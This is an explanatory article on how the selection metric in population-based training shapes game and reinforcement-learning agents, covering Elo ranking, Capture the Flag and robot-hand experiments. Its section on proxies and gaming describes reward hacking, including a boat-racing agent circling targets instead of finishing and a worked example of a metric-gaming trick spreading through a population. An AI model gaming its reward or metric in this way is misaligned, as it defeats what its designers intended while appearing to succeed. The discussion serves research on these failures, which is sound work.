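# Choosing the selection metric in population-based training of game and reinforcement-learning agents

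## What does population-based training select, and by what measure?

Population-based training trains a group of neural networks in parallel and periodically replaces the weaker ones with altered copies of the stronger ones. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to tune a training run while it is in progress. Researchers have since used it for agents that play Quake III Capture the Flag, simulated soccer and StarCraft II, and more recently for language models. The experimenter chooses the number used to rank the networks, and because low-ranked networks are replaced, that choice determines what kind of agent remains at the end.

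Most of these systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Here the policy is a neural network whose weights change during training. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards in one episode, such as a match or an attempt at a level. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps from now counts about 0.37 times as much as a point today. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return.

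Hyperparameters are settings that this process does not learn by itself. They include the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, and the entropy cost, which rewards the agent for varying its actions. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to both, and their best values can shift during a run because what an agent has to learn next depends on how much of the environment it can already reach.

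### The algorithm

Each member of the population, or worker, stores its weights θ, hyperparameters h, latest score p and step count. Jaderberg and colleagues build the method from five functions, which every worker runs itself.

1. *Step* changes the weights once by gradient descent, using the worker's current hyperparameters: θ ← step(θ | h).
2. *Eval* measures the worker and records the result as p. In the 2017 game experiments, p came from the returns of the last ten training episodes.
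3. *Ready* checks whether the worker has trained long enough since its last turn for its present hyperparameters to have had an effect. For the game agents the interval was between 1 and 10 million steps.
4. *Exploit* compares p with the scores of other workers and decides whether the worker should give up its own weights. Under one rule, truncation selection, a worker in the bottom 20% of the ranking copies the weights and hyperparameters of a random worker from the top 20%. Under another, the worker draws one rival at random and copies it only if the rival's last ten returns have a higher mean and the difference passes a statistical test.
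5. *Explore* alters the hyperparameters the worker has just copied. It multiplies each by 0.8 or 1.2, or draws a fresh value from the original range. The copied weights stay as they are.

Training then resumes from *step*. At the end, the algorithm returns the weights with the highest p. Workers write their scores and saved states to shared storage, and each worker compares itself with the others to determine whether to keep its own weights or replace them, without a central process.

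The repeated *step* is the inner loop, ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes a very large number of small changes to the weights. The other four functions form the outer loop, which makes a few large changes guided only by p. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) defines separate objectives for the two loops, J_inner and J_outer, for its Capture the Flag agents. The score p has several names, most often "fitness". "Selection metric" is a plainer term for the number used to rank workers when some are copied and others discarded.

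A replaced worker copies its donor's weights along with its settings, so it inherits everything the donor has learned, which does not happen in ordinary biological inheritance. Ancestry also narrows quickly. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, and in both, every final network descended from a single initial one. They note that this was bound to happen eventually, because each replacement copies one donor and can only reduce the number of surviving lines. The whole final population therefore carries whatever the metric favoured along the way.

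Population-based training is also greedy, according to *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021). It favors workers that are ahead now and can end with worse performance later, whereas good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of a run before lowering it. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for very large populations, which it treats as a density over possible hyperparameters. When the inner loop is much faster than the outer one, the density changes only through mutation and the average fitness that each setting produces. The equation has no separate term for settings that would improve performance later.

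### The objective and the metric

Jaderberg and colleagues distinguish the objective that the inner loop optimises, written Q̂, from the metric that the experimenter cares about, written Q. Gradient descent needs an objective whose gradient can be computed or estimated. The outer loop needs only a number to compare, so Q can be a match result or a count. In machine translation, for example, researchers grade translations by BLEU, which measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human reference. A network usually cannot optimise BLEU directly by gradient descent, so it trains on a different loss and the outer loop selects on BLEU.

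The paper's one condition, given in a parenthesis, is that the two functions ought to be correlated. It gives no reason there, but one follows from the algorithm. *Exploit* chooses among workers that the inner loop has already produced. If a rise in Q̂ carries no information about Q, the inner loop changes Q at random, and the outer loop can only copy the workers that happen to score well. If raising Q̂ tends to lower Q, each stretch of training undoes part of what the last round of copying gained. Some mismatch is tolerable, since in the paper's two-parameter toy problem population-based training reaches the optimum of Q with a Q̂ that is wrong in its details.

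The outer loop can also narrow the gap between the training reward and the selection metric by changing the reward itself. A win at the end of a long match is too rare a signal to learn from, so designers add shaping rewards, which are smaller, more frequent rewards for events along the way, such as touching the ball. Each worker can have its own weighting of these events, called its internal reward, and *explore* can change that weighting just as it changes a learning rate.

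### Three families of metric

The simplest metric is the worker's own training reward. For example, agents learning Ms. Pac-Man can be ranked by each worker's mean score over its last ten training games. Training already produces these scores, so no separate evaluation is needed. The comparison is valid only if the same play earns the same score for every worker.

Where agents play one another, results against the rest of the population can do the ranking. A raw win rate would serve, except that a worker that happened to draw weak opponents would look strong. Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, therefore selected among 32 soccer-playing agents by Elo rating, a system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Every worker i has a rating r_i, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

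P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Take a worker rated 1200 against one rated 1000. The exponent is −0.5, and 10 to that power is about 0.316, so P is 1/1.316, or 76%. Only the difference enters the formula; ratings of 2200 and 2000 give the same 76%. After the match both ratings move in proportion to the surprise:

r_i ← r_i + K(s − P), and r_j ← r_j − K(s − P)

Here s is 1 if i won, ½ if i drew and 0 if i lost, and K sets how far one result can move a rating. With K = 32, the favourite gains about 8 points for winning and loses about 24 for losing. After that loss, the ratings are about 1176 and 1024, and the formula gives the favourite just over 70%. One worker always gains what the other loses, so matches don't change the population's average rating, even if every worker has improved.

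Liu and colleagues set K to a far lower value, 0.1, because the outcome of a single short soccer match is so random. When a worker's turn comes to consider copying, it picks another at random and computes its own expected win rate against that worker from their two ratings. It copies the other worker if the rate is below 0.47, which corresponds to a deficit of roughly 21 rating points.

The third family is held-out performance. The experimenter ranks workers by how they do on tasks, maps, opponents or partners that the inner loop never trains on. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a language model on logic puzzles. They used 161,213 puzzles for training, a validation set of 229 for deciding which workers copy which, and a test set of 998 for reporting results. The separate test set is there because selection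 is itself a form of optimisation. After many rounds of copying whichever worker does best on the same 229 puzzles, the survivors' scores on those puzzles partly reflect a fit to them. Jaderberg and colleagues (2017) likewise selected image-generating networks on the score from one image classifier and reported the score from another, to avoid overfitting the reported score.

Whatever the metric, comparing workers also requires a common measure of training progress. The 2017 method compares each worker's latest score, which favours workers that have used more computation so far. Xu and colleagues compare scores at equal accumulated running time, because changing hyperparameters in their setting can alter the computation a training step needs by orders of magnitude.

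### Proxies and gaming

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the skill someone wants. Population-based training often uses one proxy for another. In the Capture the Flag work, Jaderberg and colleagues call the agents' internal reward a proxy for winning, and winning stands in for the abilities the researchers hoped to see, such as playing well with an unfamiliar teammate. The outer loop can correct the internal reward, because reward weightings that bring few wins are replaced. It can't correct a mismatch between winning and the desired abilities, because it receives only the metric.

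In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) counts the evaluator as a component of AI systems that search for research results, because any reported gain depends on how closely the evaluator's score matches true quality. The same holds for a population of game agents, where changing the selection metric produces a different training method even if the inner loop stays the same.

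*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) defines exactly when a proxy can go wrong. It calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J is the expected return. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom is safe in this sense, since it never ranks a worse outcome strictly higher. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way. The definition concerns returns, and the paper's theorems may not hold for a metric such as an Elo rating, but one can still check whether the metric ever ranks the less skilled of two workers higher.

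How well a selection metric works depends on which policies it compares. It may rank the current workers perfectly but fail on those produced by another month of training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this pattern in language models, where a high proxy score goes with real quality early in training, but later optimisation reaches outputs for which that link no longer holds.

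Gaming the metric means raising the selection metric without a matching rise in the intended skill, and it doesn't require a plan. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to circle through three targets for points and never finished the race. The agent learned this in the inner loop, because its own reward gave points for hitting the targets. Selection can produce the same result even when individuals receive no reward. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in evolving electronic circuits, where the experimenters wanted an oscillator but selection produced a circuit that picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers. The circuit had no goals, and the procedure kept it because it scored well.

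Population-based training works on the same principle, and quickly. Suppose that one worker in a population of 40 finds a trick that puts it at the top of the ranking without making it better at the task. Under truncation selection, the bottom eight workers each copy a random member of the top eight, so on average one of them copies the trick. The number of workers with the trick then doubles each round until it reaches eight. After that, all of the top eight have it and eight more workers acquire it every round, so the whole population has it after about seven rounds. This idealised count assumes that all workers go through each round together, that workers with the trick always outrank those without it, and that later training does not erase it. At the intervals used in 2017, seven rounds take between 7 and 70 million steps, out of 250 million in the Atari runs. The workers don't need any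 information about the metric, and in most set-ups they have none. Useful discoveries spread in the same way, which is much of the method's appeal.

Luck can raise the number too. Ten episodes are a small sample, and the best of 40 noisy scores probably overstates the worker's skill. The statistical test in the 2017 paper guards against some of this, and Xu and colleagues, whose validation sets are small, replace a worker only when it trails the best one by more than a set margin. A lucky score tends to fall when the same worker is measured again on the same metric, but a gamed score holds up under repeated measurement, and only a separate test of the skill itself will expose it.

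## When can workers be ranked on their own training reward?

Workers can be ranked on their own training reward when they all face the same task and identical play earns identical reward. Many single-agent games meet this condition. In Ms. Pac-Man, no hyperparameter changes the points for eating a pellet, so a worker that averages 9,000 points plays better by the game's scoring than one that averages 6,500, unless luck over a few episodes explains the gap. Faults in the scoring rules still affect the ranking, so the boat that circled through targets without finishing its race would have ranked high on its own reward.

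### The 2017 experiments

Jaderberg and colleagues tried the method on three sets of tasks of this kind. DeepMind Lab has three-dimensional, first-person levels, including mazes in which the agent has to remember where a goal is. The Atari games were Amidar, Gravitar, Ms. Pac-Man and Enduro. The StarCraft II set had six mini-games, short exercises such as collecting mineral shards or defeating a group of enemy units. In StarCraft II, the outer loop adjusted only the learning rate. In DeepMind Lab, it also adjusted the entropy cost and the unroll length, the number of steps the agent's memory learns from at a time.

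Ranking workers on the mean return of their last ten training episodes requires no extra evaluation, but during those episodes the policy is still varying its actions to explore. Two workers that have learned the same amount can therefore score differently if one explores more.

The baseline was random search with the same number of workers and training steps. Each worker kept the hyperparameters it drew at the start, and no worker copied another. The results below are average scores for the best worker at the end of training, scaled so that 100% is human performance.

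| Tasks | Workers | Random search | Population-based training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | 36% | 39% |

Results on individual tasks varied considerably around the averages. Population-based training did better on 12 of the 15 DeepMind Lab levels, with the largest gains in mazes with random layouts or goals, where one score rose from 62.0 to 92.4 and another from 114.2 to 149.4. It did no better on the other three levels, and at worst the score fell from 39.0 to 36.7. In StarCraft II, the score for defeating a mixed group of enemies rose from 94.6 to 124.7, while the score for gathering minerals and gas hardly changed (3,345.8 against 3,345.3).

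Population size also mattered. With 80 workers, population-based training beat random search on all four Atari games, scoring 9,001 points against 6,506 in Ms. Pac-Man. With ten workers, it lost to random search on Ms. Pac-Man and Amidar, but the margins were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the weaker results of small populations to greediness, since a few workers can't maintain enough variety to escape a poor solution.

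The Atari set-up comes close to breaking the condition. Its agent was a two-level network in which the upper level sets goals for the lower level, which earns an extra "intrinsic" reward for pursuing them. The outer loop could change the weight of that reward. If the ranking had included the intrinsic reward, a worker could have moved up simply because the weight increased. The scores in the paper are game points, which are counted the same way whatever the weight.

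### Workers with different training objectives

The paper's toy problem shows what happens when the outer loop can alter the training score. A worker has two weights, a and b, and its true score is

Q = 1.2 − (a² + b²)

which is highest, at 1.2, when both weights are 0. The worker cannot train on Q directly. It trains on

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀a² + h₁b²)

where h₀ and h₁ are hyperparameters. Jaderberg and colleagues start two workers at a = b = 0.9, one with h₀ = 1 and h₁ = 0, the other with the values reversed. Left alone, the worker with h₁ = 0 brings a down to 0 and never changes b. Its training score reaches the maximum of 1.2, but its true score is 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The other worker does the same with a and b exchanged. When the weaker worker copies the stronger every four steps and then alters its hyperparameters, the pair reaches the true optimum.

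That experiment ranked workers on Q, the true score, and the paper does not include a run that ranks them on Q̂. As an illustration not taken from the paper, suppose one worker has barely trained, with a = b = 0.9 and h₀ = h₁ = 0.001, and another has trained well, with a = b = 0.1 and h₀ = h₁ = 1.

| | Training score Q̂ | True score Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barely trained (a = b = 0.9, h = 0.001) | 1.2 − 0.001 × 1.62 = 1.198 | 1.2 − 1.62 = −0.42 |
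| Well trained (a = b = 0.1, h = 1) | 1.2 − 0.02 = 1.18 | 1.2 − 0.02 = 1.18 |

Ranking on the training score makes the well-trained worker copy the barely trained one. The population would lose nearly all its progress and adopt hyperparameters that almost stop further progress. Gradient ascent on Q̂ with a learning rate of 0.05 multiplies a by 1 − 0.1h₀ at each step. About 21 steps reduce a from 0.9 to 0.1 when h₀ = 1, but only to 0.898 when h₀ = 0.001.

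Selection would also push the hyperparameters in the wrong direction. For any fixed nonzero weights, a smaller h gives a higher Q̂, so a worker whose h shrinks in the *explore* step immediately gains rank without learning. If each change multiplies h by 0.8, 31 consecutive reductions take it from 1 to below 0.001.

The training score in the toy problem can never exceed 1.2, but a return has no fixed upper limit when its reward weights can change. Suppose a worker's return is a weighted sum of game events, such as 1 for each touch of the ball and 10 for each goal. If *explore* raises every weight by 20%, the return rises by 20% for exactly the same play. After ten such increases the return is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times what it was, so a worker that used to collect 100 per match now collects 619. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but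 the worker now outranks any rival that kept the original weights and scores up to six times as much as it does under those weights. At the 2017 intervals between turns, ten increases could fit into 10 to 100 million steps.

When all workers share the same reward, a worker can't raise its return through a change in its reward weights, but it can once the outer loop changes those weights. Capture the Flag workers have different internal rewards from the start, so their returns are never on a common scale. In the soccer experiments of Liu and colleagues, the penalty for conceding a goal evolved towards zero early in training. Ranking by return would have counted that change as an improvement even if the agents played no better.

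Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) had to deal with the same problem in *DexPBT*, where they trained simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to pick up an object, throw it, or move it to a series of target positions. The reward has five main coefficients, for reaching towards the object, lifting it, having picked it up, bringing it closer to the target and succeeding. When a worker's settings mutate, each coefficient has a 20% chance of being multiplied or divided by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5. In the best agent from one two-arm run, all five had risen by between roughly 10% and 50%. The coefficient for success went from 1,000 to 1,322.7 and the one for reaching from 50 to 74.8. The same movements would therefore have earned noticeably more reward under the final coefficients than under the starting ones.

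Petrenko and colleagues ranked workers on task success, so the increase in reward coefficients by itself gave that agent no advantage in selection. An inflated reward doesn't harm a worker's learning either. The inner-loop algorithm normalises returns, which helps keep training stable and makes learning insensitive to the overall scale of the reward. One run can't show whether the larger coefficients helped the agent learn or were inherited by chance.

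Even the number of successes turned out to be a poor basis for comparison. Early in training, an attempt counts as a success if the object comes within 7.5 cm of its target. Once a worker manages more than three successes in a row, its tolerance shrinks by a tenth, and this repeats until it reaches 1 cm. Workers progress at different speeds, so at any moment some of them are attempting an easier task. The selection metric therefore combines the tolerance ε, in centimetres, with the number of consecutive successes N:

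- while ε is above 1 cm, the score is (7.5 − ε)/6.5 + 0.01N
- once ε reaches 1 cm, the score is 1 + N

A worker with eight successes at 4 cm gets 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. A worker with only three successes at 2 cm gets 0.85 + 0.03 = 0.88 and ranks higher, although a count of successes alone would rank it much lower. The same problem arises wherever workers move through a curriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks, at their own pace, because a high return may only mean that a worker is still on an early stage.

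### Games with an opponent

In a two-sided game, a worker's return can mislead even when every worker has the same reward function, because it also depends on the opponent's skill. Suppose a win gives a reward of +1 and a loss gives −1. If the members of a population play only one another, every win is another member's loss, so their average return is exactly zero throughout training, however much they improve. Unity's *ELO Rating System* advises developers who train agents in that game engine to track a rating instead of cumulative reward in adversarial games, since an agent of fixed skill gets more reward against weak opponents than against strong ones.

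Even if returns average zero, they can still rank workers, depending on who plays whom. If every worker plays enough matches against opponents drawn evenly from the whole population, stronger workers win more often and the ranking is reasonable at that moment. With few matches, chance differences in opponents can reverse the ranking. A worker with an Elo rating of 1100 should win 64% of its matches against opponents rated 1000, while a worker rated 1300 should win only 36% against opponents rated 1400. Ranking on recent results would put the 1100 worker well ahead, although the 1300 worker would win about 76% of matches between the two.

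Matchmaking makes this worse. Experimenters often pair workers of similar strength, because neither side learns much from a match whose result is never in doubt. Suppose two workers are rated 1000 and 1400, so that the stronger would win 91% of their direct matches. If each meets only opponents within 80 points of its own rating, its chance of winning each match is between 39% and 61%, and its average is close to one half if its opponents are as often above it as below. The two workers then have nearly the same expected return. Any difference between their measured returns is mostly chance, since the win rate over ten evenly matched games has a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The more evenly workers are matched, the less their win rates reflect their skill. Their skill shows instead in the strength of their opponents, which the return leaves out.

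Shaping rewards have the same problem. A worker whose opponents leave the ball alone will collect more reward for touching it, so its return will rise even if it plays no better.

### How much of the gain comes from the ranking?

Even when training reward meets the conditions, a population that beats its baseline is weak evidence that the ranking picked out better workers, because population-based training changes several things at once. Jaderberg and colleagues tried to separate these effects in their 2017 paper, using 20 workers on four DeepMind Lab levels. The full method beat random search on all four. Copying weights without changing hyperparameters did better than random search on two levels (56.0 against 42.6, and 34.6 against 27.9) and worse on the other two (56.3 against 77.4, and 74.2 against 82.2). They concluded that the best results need both copying weights and changing hyperparameters.

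*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on simulated walking and running robots. It used 32 workers and evaluated each over 512 episodes, so measurement noise can't have had much influence. With all hyperparameters held fixed, copying the best weights every million steps helped on two tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, but on other tasks it could fall behind 32 workers that never copied. When the outer loop also changed the learning rate and entropy cost, ordinary population-based training finished behind random search on four of five tasks after a billion steps. On Walker2D it scored 3,822 after 50 million steps and only 3,870 after a billion, compared with 7,005 for random search.

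The ranking in these runs was accurate, since workers with higher scores were walking better at the time. The problem was that the method was greedy. Lowering the learning rate or the entropy cost often brings an immediate gain, so workers with low values replaced the others and the population stopped exploring. In one Humanoid run, progress ended after 340 million steps. Doulazmi and colleagues trace such failures to solutions like running on one leg, which earn good reward and are hard to abandon. Copying less often, every 10 to 50 million steps, beat random search in most cases.

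An October 2026 analysis casts doubt more directly on the credit given to selection. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, studied agents whose task changes repeatedly during training, for example because a fixed offset is added to the agent's observations. One method trained a population of eight learners with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. After every ten updates per learner, the learner with the lowest mean training return copied the weights of the learner with the highest. Hyperparameters did not change. In 8 of 18 settings, this population balanced learning new tasks and remembering old ones better than any other reinforcement-learning method in the study.

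The eight learners took turns to keep the total computation equal to that of a single PPO run, so each made only an eighth as many updates. The researchers then trained one PPO agent on its own for an eighth of the usual updates. The scores below are for learning each new task, and range from 0 for an untrained network to 1 for the best result among the runs compared.

| | Acrobot | MountainCar | CartPole |
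| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with all updates | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| PPO with an eighth of the updates | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Population of eight | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

A single agent with fewer updates recovered most of the population's advantage, and on Acrobot it did slightly better. This is probably because PPO gradually loses its ability to learn new tasks as updates accumulate, and fewer updates delay that loss. Nisioti and colleagues conclude that selection is not needed for Acrobot and MountainCar. The population would have done about as well whether training return was a good or a useless guide to which learner was better.

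The result was different on HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged simulated robot learns to run. This task needs many updates, and the single agent, with an eighth of the updates, scored 0.77 in one setting and 0.58 in another, against 0.98 and 0.82 for the population. Copying the best learner made up the difference. Doulazmi and colleagues also found that copying helped on HalfCheetah, in a different set-up with no changes of task. These results suggest that ranking on training return helps where learning is slow and runs drift apart, but may contribute little where one well-adjusted run would have solved the task.

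The 2026 explanation can't account for the 2017 gains, because in 2017 each worker trained for as many steps as the random-search workers did. It also covers only tasks that change during training, and the results behind it are for the average of the eight learners' weights, not the top-ranked learner. More generally, a population may outperform a single-run baseline because each learner gets a different number of updates, because the hyperparameters change, or because of the copying itself, which in the 2026 experiment also restarts the optimiser's running averages.

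Xu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for selection in language models. Starting from well-tuned hyperparameters, eight learners that copied one another without mutation did about as well as the full method, and both beat eight independent learners with the same resources each. From a poor starting configuration, selection alone prevented a large drop in performance but ended with lower test accuracy than the full method. They ranked learners on held-out puzzles, so the result supports selection but does not show that training reward would have worked as well. A direct test of the metric would hold the population, number of updates and amount of copying fixed, and compare copying the highest-ranked member with copying a random one.

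## How were the Capture the Flag agents selected, and what did it achieve?

DeepMind trained its Capture the Flag agents on one measure and selected them on another, winning. Jaderberg and colleagues described the agents in a 2018 preprint and in *Science* in May 2019. Liu and colleagues built their soccer experiments on the same design. The Capture the Flag study shows in detail how selection on winning can work, but it has no run that kept the population the same and changed the metric.

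The game is a modified version of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena, with two players on each team. A player scores a capture by touching the flag in the opposing base and carrying it home, if their own team's flag is still there. Players can tag opponents with a laser-like gadget. A tagged player drops the flag if carrying it and returns to their base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each indoor training game used a new map, while outdoor games used about a thousand maps that the researchers had generated in advance.

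Each agent received an 84 × 84 pixel image 15 times a second and chose one of 540 combinations of moving, turning, jumping and tagging. It had no map or list of player positions, and it could not message its teammate.

### Two objectives

The population had 30 workers. Each had its own internal reward, a table of 13 weights, one for each type of game event. The inner and outer loops then had separate goals:

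J_inner = E[ Σ γ^t · w(ρ_t) ]

J_outer = P(the worker's team wins)

In the first line, ρ_t is the event at step t, w(ρ_t) is the worker's weight for that event, and γ is 0.99. Both quantities are averages over maps, teammates and opponents.

Winning could not serve as the training reward because of the discount factor. A five-minute game has 4,500 steps, and at γ = 0.99 a reward loses half its value in 69 steps, or less than five seconds. At the start of a game, a reward of 1 for winning at the end is worth 0.99^4500, about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Agents trained on the match result alone learned nothing. Winning is not one of the 13 events, so in the full system the match result affected the agents only through selection.

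The outer loop used one signal per match, whether the agent's team won. The inner loop also received the stream of game events, and the designers decided in advance which events were good or bad. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own account of the published study, describes the agents as learning only from the one signal per match.

| Event | Sign of the internal reward | Points in Quake's own scoring |
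| --- | --- | --- |
| The worker captures the flag | + | 6 |
| A teammate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| The worker tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| The worker tags an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| The worker picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| The worker returns its own flag | + | 1 |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag (two events) | + | 0 |
| An opponent tags the worker, with or without the flag (two events) | − | 0 |
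| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag (three events) | − | 0 |

Each worker's starting weights were these signs multiplied by a random scale between 0.1 and 10. Two workers that played identically could therefore have returns that differed by a factor of 100. Later changes multiplied a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, which kept its sign, so the outer loop could make a conceded capture count for more or less but could not turn the penalty into a reward.

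### From match results to copying

A training game began with one worker drawn at random. Three others then joined it, and each candidate's chance of selection was proportional to

exp( −(P − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 1/6

where P is the first worker's estimated probability of beating the candidate. A candidate of equal strength has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.61 when P is two-thirds and to 0.14 when P is five-sixths. If the result is certain, the weight is 0.011, so such a pairing is about 90 times less likely than an even one. The four workers were then split at random into two teams, which meant that teammates as well as opponents tended to have similar ratings.

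With matchmaking of this kind, raw win rates reveal little about skill, so the researchers ranked workers by Elo rating. They extended Elo's formula to teams by assuming that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings:

P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_blue − R_red)/400))

R_blue and R_red are the sums of the workers' ratings on each team, so workers rated 1100 and 1000 have an even chance against two workers rated 1050. The ratings are the values that make the observed results most likely, counting a draw as half a win.

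When it was a worker's turn to possibly copy another, the system picked a second worker at random and calculated the probability that two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. Using two copies of each doubles the rating gap. If one worker is rated 1100 and the other 1000, Elo's original formula gives the stronger one a 64% chance of winning, while the two-copy calculation gives 76%.

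That two-copy match almost never took place in training. Each game used four different workers, so the closest case was a worker playing beside one that had recently copied it. The probability is therefore extrapolated from games with mixed teams, and the formula has no term for how well two particular players combine. If two copies of a worker rushed to the enemy base and left their own undefended, the estimate would be too high. The two-copy calculation affects how large a rating gap must be before one worker copies another, but not the order of the ranking, because the probability always rises with the difference between the two individual ratings. Other weaknesses of Elo ratings, such as their inability to represent cycles in which no single ranking is right, matter more for the ranking itself.

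#### The 70% rule

The preprint's rule for copying is hard to interpret. If an agent's estimated win probability was "less than 70%", then "the losing agent" copied "the better agent". Taken literally, the rule would make a worker rated 1050 copy one rated 1000, because the higher-rated worker's chance of winning is only 64%. The survey *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) paraphrases the rule in a way that has the same problem. In its version, an agent copies another that it "cannot win" against, with a 70% win rate as the example. In IEEE Spectrum, Philip Ross took the rule to mean that a worker copies when its chances of winning are less than 70% as high as the other's.

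| Interpretation | The worker copies if its chance of winning is below | Individual rating gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Literal | 70% | up to 74 points ahead |
| Ratio of chances (Ross) | 41% | at least 31 points behind |
| The other worker wins more than 70% of the time | 30% | at least 74 points behind |

The third interpretation is the most plausible because it treats 70% as a head-to-head probability, as the preprint does, and has the losing worker do the copying. Under the literal rule, two equally skilled workers would copy each other at every opportunity, which would reduce the population's variety without improving its play. Related systems also set the threshold below one half, as Liu and colleagues did in their soccer experiments. In *Sample Factory* (2020), which trained eight agents to play the shooter Doom, a worker copied the best one when its own win rate was less than half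 the best worker's.

This is still an inference from the wording and from similar systems. The interpretation affects how often workers copied one another, and therefore how quickly the population lost variety. A higher rating was better under all three interpretations, so what the metric favoured is the same in each case.

#### Changes after copying

Each reward weight and hyperparameter that a worker inherited had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, except the time scale of the agent's slower memory, for which the system picked a new value from 5 to 19 steps. If the changes were independent, a copy had a 51% chance (0.95¹³) of leaving all 13 reward weights unchanged. Changes were much rarer than in the 2017 method, where *explore* could alter every hyperparameter after each copy.

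After each such change, the worker played at least 1,000 games, or about 83 hours of play, before it could change again. A worker therefore had at most about 450 chances to change over a full run of 450,000 games. The long interval also reduced the influence of luck. Over 1,000 evenly matched games, the win rate has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 16 points over ten games.

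### How the rewards changed

Early in training, workers had a large reward weight for picking up the opposing flag. That weight later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture roughly doubled. These are relative magnitudes, so part of the doubling may come from decreases in other weights. Four successive 20% increases about double a weight, and that many could occur in a lineage over hundreds of turns.

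The order makes sense for the game, because an agent that cannot yet find the enemy flag needs a reward for reaching it, and once it can do that reliably, defence has more effect on whether it wins. The agents' behaviour changed in a similar sequence. Jaderberg and colleagues sorted two-second stretches of play into 32 types and found that waiting in the opponents' base appeared early, following a teammate was common mid-training and then mostly disappeared, and defending the home base became more frequent towards the end. They link the late rise in defence to the larger penalty for conceding.

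The evidence for that connection is that the two changed at about the same time. No experiment trained new agents on the late reward weights from the start, and none kept the early weights until the end. Chance may also have played a part, since copying a successful worker also passes on weights that had nothing to do with its success.

Selection on winning did not keep the agents close to human play. Their mixture of behaviours was most like that of human players after 200,000 games, less than half-way through training. By then they had already passed the rating of strong human players, according to the 2019 account. Further training made them win more often but play less like people, which suits the aim of winning but is a drawback if the aim is a partner that people find familiar.

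### What the comparisons isolate

The researchers trained several simpler versions of the agent and compared them by Elo rating on new maps. They also tested them on "fetch", a version of the game in which two copies of the same agent collect as many flags as they can without opponents. None of the agents in the table below had trained on fetch, and each score is an average over matches on unfamiliar indoor maps.

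| Agent | Training reward | How workers were ranked | Flags per match in fetch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted Quake bots | none | none | 14 |
| Self-play with shaping | Quake's points | one policy, so no ranking | 9 |
| Population with fixed shaping | Quake's points | Elo-based win probability | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 13 evolving weights | Elo-based win probability | 23 |
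| Full agent | 13 evolving weights | Elo-based win probability | 37 |

In the Elo comparison, the agent that learned from match results alone stayed near a random player's rating of about 500. The self-play agent trained with Quake's points improved, then levelled off below strong human players. The full agent passed the average human player after about 100,000 games and strong human players after about 180,000, and finished near 1600.

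Moving from self-play to the population with fixed shaping changes at least three things. Agents meet a variety of teammates and opponents instead of copies of themselves, the outer loop adjusts their hyperparameters, and weak workers copy strong ones. The gain of five flags in fetch could come from any of these. On the first change, *Sample Factory* reports that its population-trained Doom agent won 78, lost 3 and drew 19 of 100 matches against an agent trained only on scripted bots, which had overfitted to one type of opponent. This is good evidence for training against learning opponents, but both agents came from populations, so the result does not show what the choice of metric contributed.

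Evolving the reward weights raised the fetch score from 14 to 23, but the outer loop may not account for the whole gain, because the two versions also started from different rewards. Quake's scoring gives points for only 6 of the 13 events and has no penalties, while the evolving scheme started with all 13 events and penalised five of them. The study did not include a third version with the same 13 starting weights and no evolution, which would have separated the effect of a richer starting reward from the effect of selection.

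The largest gain in fetch, from 23 to 37, came from network design. The full agent has one memory that updates at every step and a slower one that updates less often, while the version before it has a single memory. Selection worked the same way in both. Network design also mattered in follow-up work. *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues, 2020) improved results in Capture the Flag by training an agent with one slow memory and three fast ones, using an extra training term to push the fast ones towards similar policies.

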